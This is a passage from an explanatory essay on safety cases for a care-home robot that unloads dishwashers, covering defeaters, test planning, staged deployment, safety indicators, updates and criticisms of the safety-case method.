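| 2. Dropped or broken items injure at most one person per million items | Staged trials with wet, sloping and snagged glasses | The trials leave out a dangerous situation |
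| 3. The robot never lifts a knife | Inspection of racks that staff have loaded; trials with hidden knives | A knife lies under a bowl, and the gripper closes on both |
| 4. The robot stops when its operating conditions no longer hold | Trials with a lamp off, the camera moved and unlisted items in the rack | A cracked tumbler looks the same as a sound one |
| 5. A stopped robot endangers nobody, even if no staff come for ten minutes | Stops staged at every point of a pick | The arm stops across the way to the fire exit |

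Claims 1 to 3 cover normal work, and claims 4 and 5 cover situations outside the agreed conditions. The supplier also has to argue that these five claims are enough. Any injury that none of them covers, such as the robot's base rolling over somebody's foot, would be a defeater for that argument.

### Where apparent ease gets into the case

When the robot lifts an upturned mug out of the rack, water pooled in its base runs onto the floor. An hour later, a resident slips. Every pick succeeded, the arm hit nobody and nothing broke, so none of the five claims covers this injury. A carer would have tipped the mug over the sink without thinking and wiped up any drips.

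In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues warn analysts to consider interactions outside the robot's task as well as those within it. This is difficult for a familiar job because people take many precautions without noticing. The case should therefore include the defeater that the hazard list covers only what people could remember doing. To answer it, the supplier could film carers unloading several racks and go through the video frame by frame, as Jang did with his package of dates. Every small precaution, such as setting a chipped glass aside, points to a hazard that the robot may not deal with.

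Loose descriptions cause a different problem. A supplier might write that the robot handles "kitchen items", which includes crystal vases, graters and baby bottles that the supplier has probably never tested. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose operating conditions mention only "walls" and "doors", although some sensors can't detect translucent ones. They also point out that too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. A sensible compromise is to include a property if it changes how the robot could fail. Such a description would include the slope of a tumbler's sides but might leave out the colour of a mug's pattern.

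Somebody must also be able to tell when a condition no longer holds. The robot can't easily measure how wet a glass is, but it could wait until an hour after the dishwasher finishes. In a similar example from SACE, a car can't directly measure whether rainfall exceeds the permitted maximum, so it uses the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a proxy. The defeater is that the proxy can be wrong. An hour may be long enough to dry a tumbler but not the hollow base of a mug.

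People also tend to think that a task that looks easy needs fewer tests. A supplier who considers mugs trivial may test ten lifts and move on to wine glasses, but ten faultless lifts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The safety case should justify the size of each test by the harm a failure could do. If the only reason given is that mugs are easy, an assessor can record that as a defeater.

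Finally, the supplier may rely on staff to step in if something goes wrong. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. A carer can't catch a glass that is already falling, and people also lose skills they seldom use.

Suppose the robot would cause 0.58 dangerous events a year without help, as in the earlier example, and the supplier assumes that staff prevent nine in ten. That would leave about 0.06. But suppose a carer is in the kitchen for a third of these events, is watching the robot in a quarter of those cases, and reacts in time in half of the cases she sees. She then prevents

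1/3 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/24

of the events, or about 4%, which leaves 0.56 a year. The defeater is that the carer is busy, and the supplier can answer it only by making the robot safe enough without her, or by paying somebody to watch it and showing that this works.

### A test plan based on the defeaters

Hawkins and colleagues want tests to cover every safety requirement, the range of operating conditions and their combinations, the expected scenarios, and rare cases that could do serious harm. They leave it to the team to choose the tests. The plan below is one way to do that for the kitchen, with variations chosen for the failures they could cause:

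| Possible cause of failure | Settings to test |
|---|---|
| Low friction | Dry; wet; film of rinse aid |
| Squeezing pushes the item out | Straight sides; slight slope; steep slope |
| Missing depth data | Opaque; clear; shiny |
| Hidden parts | In full view; half hidden; mostly hidden |
| Snags | Free; rim caught; handle caught |
| Camera error | Aligned; 1 cm out; 2 cm out |
| Poor image | Normal light; glare; one lamp off |

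The tester starts with every condition at its easiest setting, then changes one at a time. This takes 15 scenes, one unchanged and 14 altered, and shows which changes are enough on their own to make the robot fail.

Some failures appear only when conditions combine. Suppose the gripper presses with 15 newtons. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to hold a wet tumbler with straight sides or a dry one with sloping sides. A wet tumbler with sloping sides needs 23.9 newtons, so the robot would drop it despite passing separate tests on the other two.

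Seven factors with three settings each have 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Software testers often reduce such a number by choosing scenes so that every pair of settings from different factors occurs together at least once, which takes 18 scenes here. Making 20 attempts in each of the 33 scenes means 660 attempts, or five and a half hours at 30 seconds each, plus the time to set up the scenes.

Testing 18 scenes takes little effort, but it can still miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. Any three of the factors have 27 combinations, so 18 scenes leave out at least nine. The tester should add the worst plausible ones by hand, such as a wet, steeply sloping glass with its rim caught on a prong. The 20 attempts per scene are meant only to find weaknesses, so where a failure could hurt somebody, the supplier also needs the 300 staged trials.

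The supplier must set the limits before testing starts, including what counts as a failure and what happens after one. Suppose the true rate of harmful releases in staged snags is exactly 1%. The robot then has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 snags without one. If the supplier makes a small, useless adjustment after every failed series and starts again, the chance of at least one faultless series in ten is

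1 − 0.951¹⁰ ≈ 0.4

A safety case would look convincing if it mentioned only the last test series, so it should list every series the supplier started and the reason for each repeat.

The last part of the plan is a long run in the real kitchen. Care home staff load the racks as usual, the robot unloads 20 loads in a row, and nobody resets anything between picks. The tester counts every intervention, even small ones such as straightening a bowl. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, warns that a robot may have few collisions but depend on an engineer who keeps restarting it or an operator who rewrites its instructions. He proposes a short standard record of the trials, interventions, set-up effort, software status and known exclusions, in which researchers write "not measured" where they have no result. That would stop a reader from assuming a supplier had tested the robot with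 wheelchair users when it had not.

### Releasing the robot in stages

Even a good test plan misses some hazardous scenarios, so the care home should let people near the robot gradually. In the first month, the robot could work behind a locked kitchen door. In the second, a trained carer could stay in the room, and in the third, other staff could come and go. Residents would enter only after that, with the arm moving more slowly at first. The robot would move to the next stage only if it had stayed within limits agreed in advance.

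The early stages test some claims much better than others. Running the arm behind a locked door for a month produces 2,400 picks but doesn't test whether the arm stops for people. The supplier has to test that with staged approaches before anybody enters.

Once the robot is in use, the care home needs measurements that would reveal a false assumption before it leads to an injury. UL 4600 uses the term "safety performance indicators" for measurements tied to claims in the case. For the kitchen, they might be:

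| Indicator | Limit | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses that catch on a prong | 2 a month | That snags occur once in 10,000 picks |
| Knives left in the rack | 0 | That staff remove them |
| People within reach of the moving arm | 0 | That the arm stops in time |
| Unlisted items that the robot picks up | 0 | That it keeps to its operating conditions |
| Time until staff attend to a stopped robot | 10 minutes | That claim 5 allows enough time |

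These can reveal a problem quickly. If snags occur once in 10,000 picks, the care home should expect 0.24 a month, and the chance of three or more in a month is about 1 in 500. If three occur in the first month, the assumption behind the staged trials is probably wrong. The supplier should then reopen claim 2, even if nobody has been hurt and no glass has broken.

*ACCESS* (2024), which develops a safety case for an underwater robot, argues more generally that some of the work of assuring safety has to move from development to operation. For a care home, this means somebody must have the time to check the indicators and the authority to switch the robot off.

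### What to argue again after an update

Hawkins and colleagues require the AMLAS deployment stage for the first installation of a learned component and for every update. What else the supplier has to repeat depends on what has changed. If the supplier retrains the unloading policy, it has to repeat the tests for claims 2 to 5. Claim 1 can stand if the update leaves the stop function and the arm's speed limits unchanged. The supplier has to re-examine claims 2 and 4 for new tumblers, even if the software stays the same.

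The old test data may also be less useful. Once developers have studied the robot's failures in a set of trials and retrained it to avoid them, those trials are part of its training. The supplier can repeat them to check that the fault is gone, but needs new trials, hidden from the developers, to find out whether the robot has improved in general. Agia has developed a method that traces successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most. This could help developers correct the cause of a dropped glass instead of adding more examples of that glass, though they would still need new trials.

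A supplier might also run the new policy in the background while the old one controls the arm, and compare their commands. Hawkins and colleagues suggest this shadow deployment as one form of testing. Its serious limit for a robot arm is that it can't reveal covariate shift, because the new policy's inputs all come from situations that the old one has created.

The care home should keep the old version available. If an indicator crosses its limit after an update, the supplier can then restore the version the previous safety case covered, provided nothing else in the kitchen has changed.

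### The case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The belief that unloading a dishwasher is easy could lead people to treat a kitchen robot's safety case the same way, with less justification, since the robot doesn't have 30 years of service behind it.

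In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the more general criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. A document whose top line is "the robot is safe" encourages this confirmation bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further complaints from researchers, including a lack of guidance on building a good argument and difficulty expressing how confident the writers are.

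Defenders of safety cases usually recommend independent review. It helps, but the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave criticised severely. A reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to find faults, and must be able to delay the robot's release without losing the next contract.

Defeaters are a more direct answer to Leveson, who recommended that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe. But writers can choose doubts they already know how to answer. The supplier could reduce this problem by asking night staff, residents' relatives and a rival engineer to contribute defeaters. The manager can also ask which defeaters led to a change in the robot, its operating conditions or the tests, because if none did, the supplier probably didn't look very hard.

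Fixed minimum rules keep a persuasive safety case from overriding requirements that shouldn't be open to argument. A regulator could require a stop function at a stated Performance Level and ban robots from carrying blades near residents, regardless of the safety case. Ando similarly proposes that a robot be judged ready for use only if it meets minimum thresholds for safety, security and updates, however high its success rate. But nobody can write a rule for a hazard that nobody has thought of. A kitchen robot therefore needs rules for known dangers and a safety case for what is particular to its kitchen.

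Expert opinion on safety cases for autonomous machines is mostly favourable but not unanimous. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls them the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous aircraft systems. The paper also notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them. Such endorsements don't show that safety cases prevent accidents, and Leveson complained that there was little evidence on whether they do.

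Outsiders could judge the method better if companies published complete safety cases, but they rarely do. In 2025 the driverless truck company Aurora announced that it had completed its safety case before starting driverless deliveries in Texas, and it published a report on its approach to safety. That same year, Waymo published guidelines on how it decides whether new driving software is ready for release. Robot suppliers can learn from both documents what a mature company considers, but neither includes all the evidence an outsider would need to check the company's conclusion.
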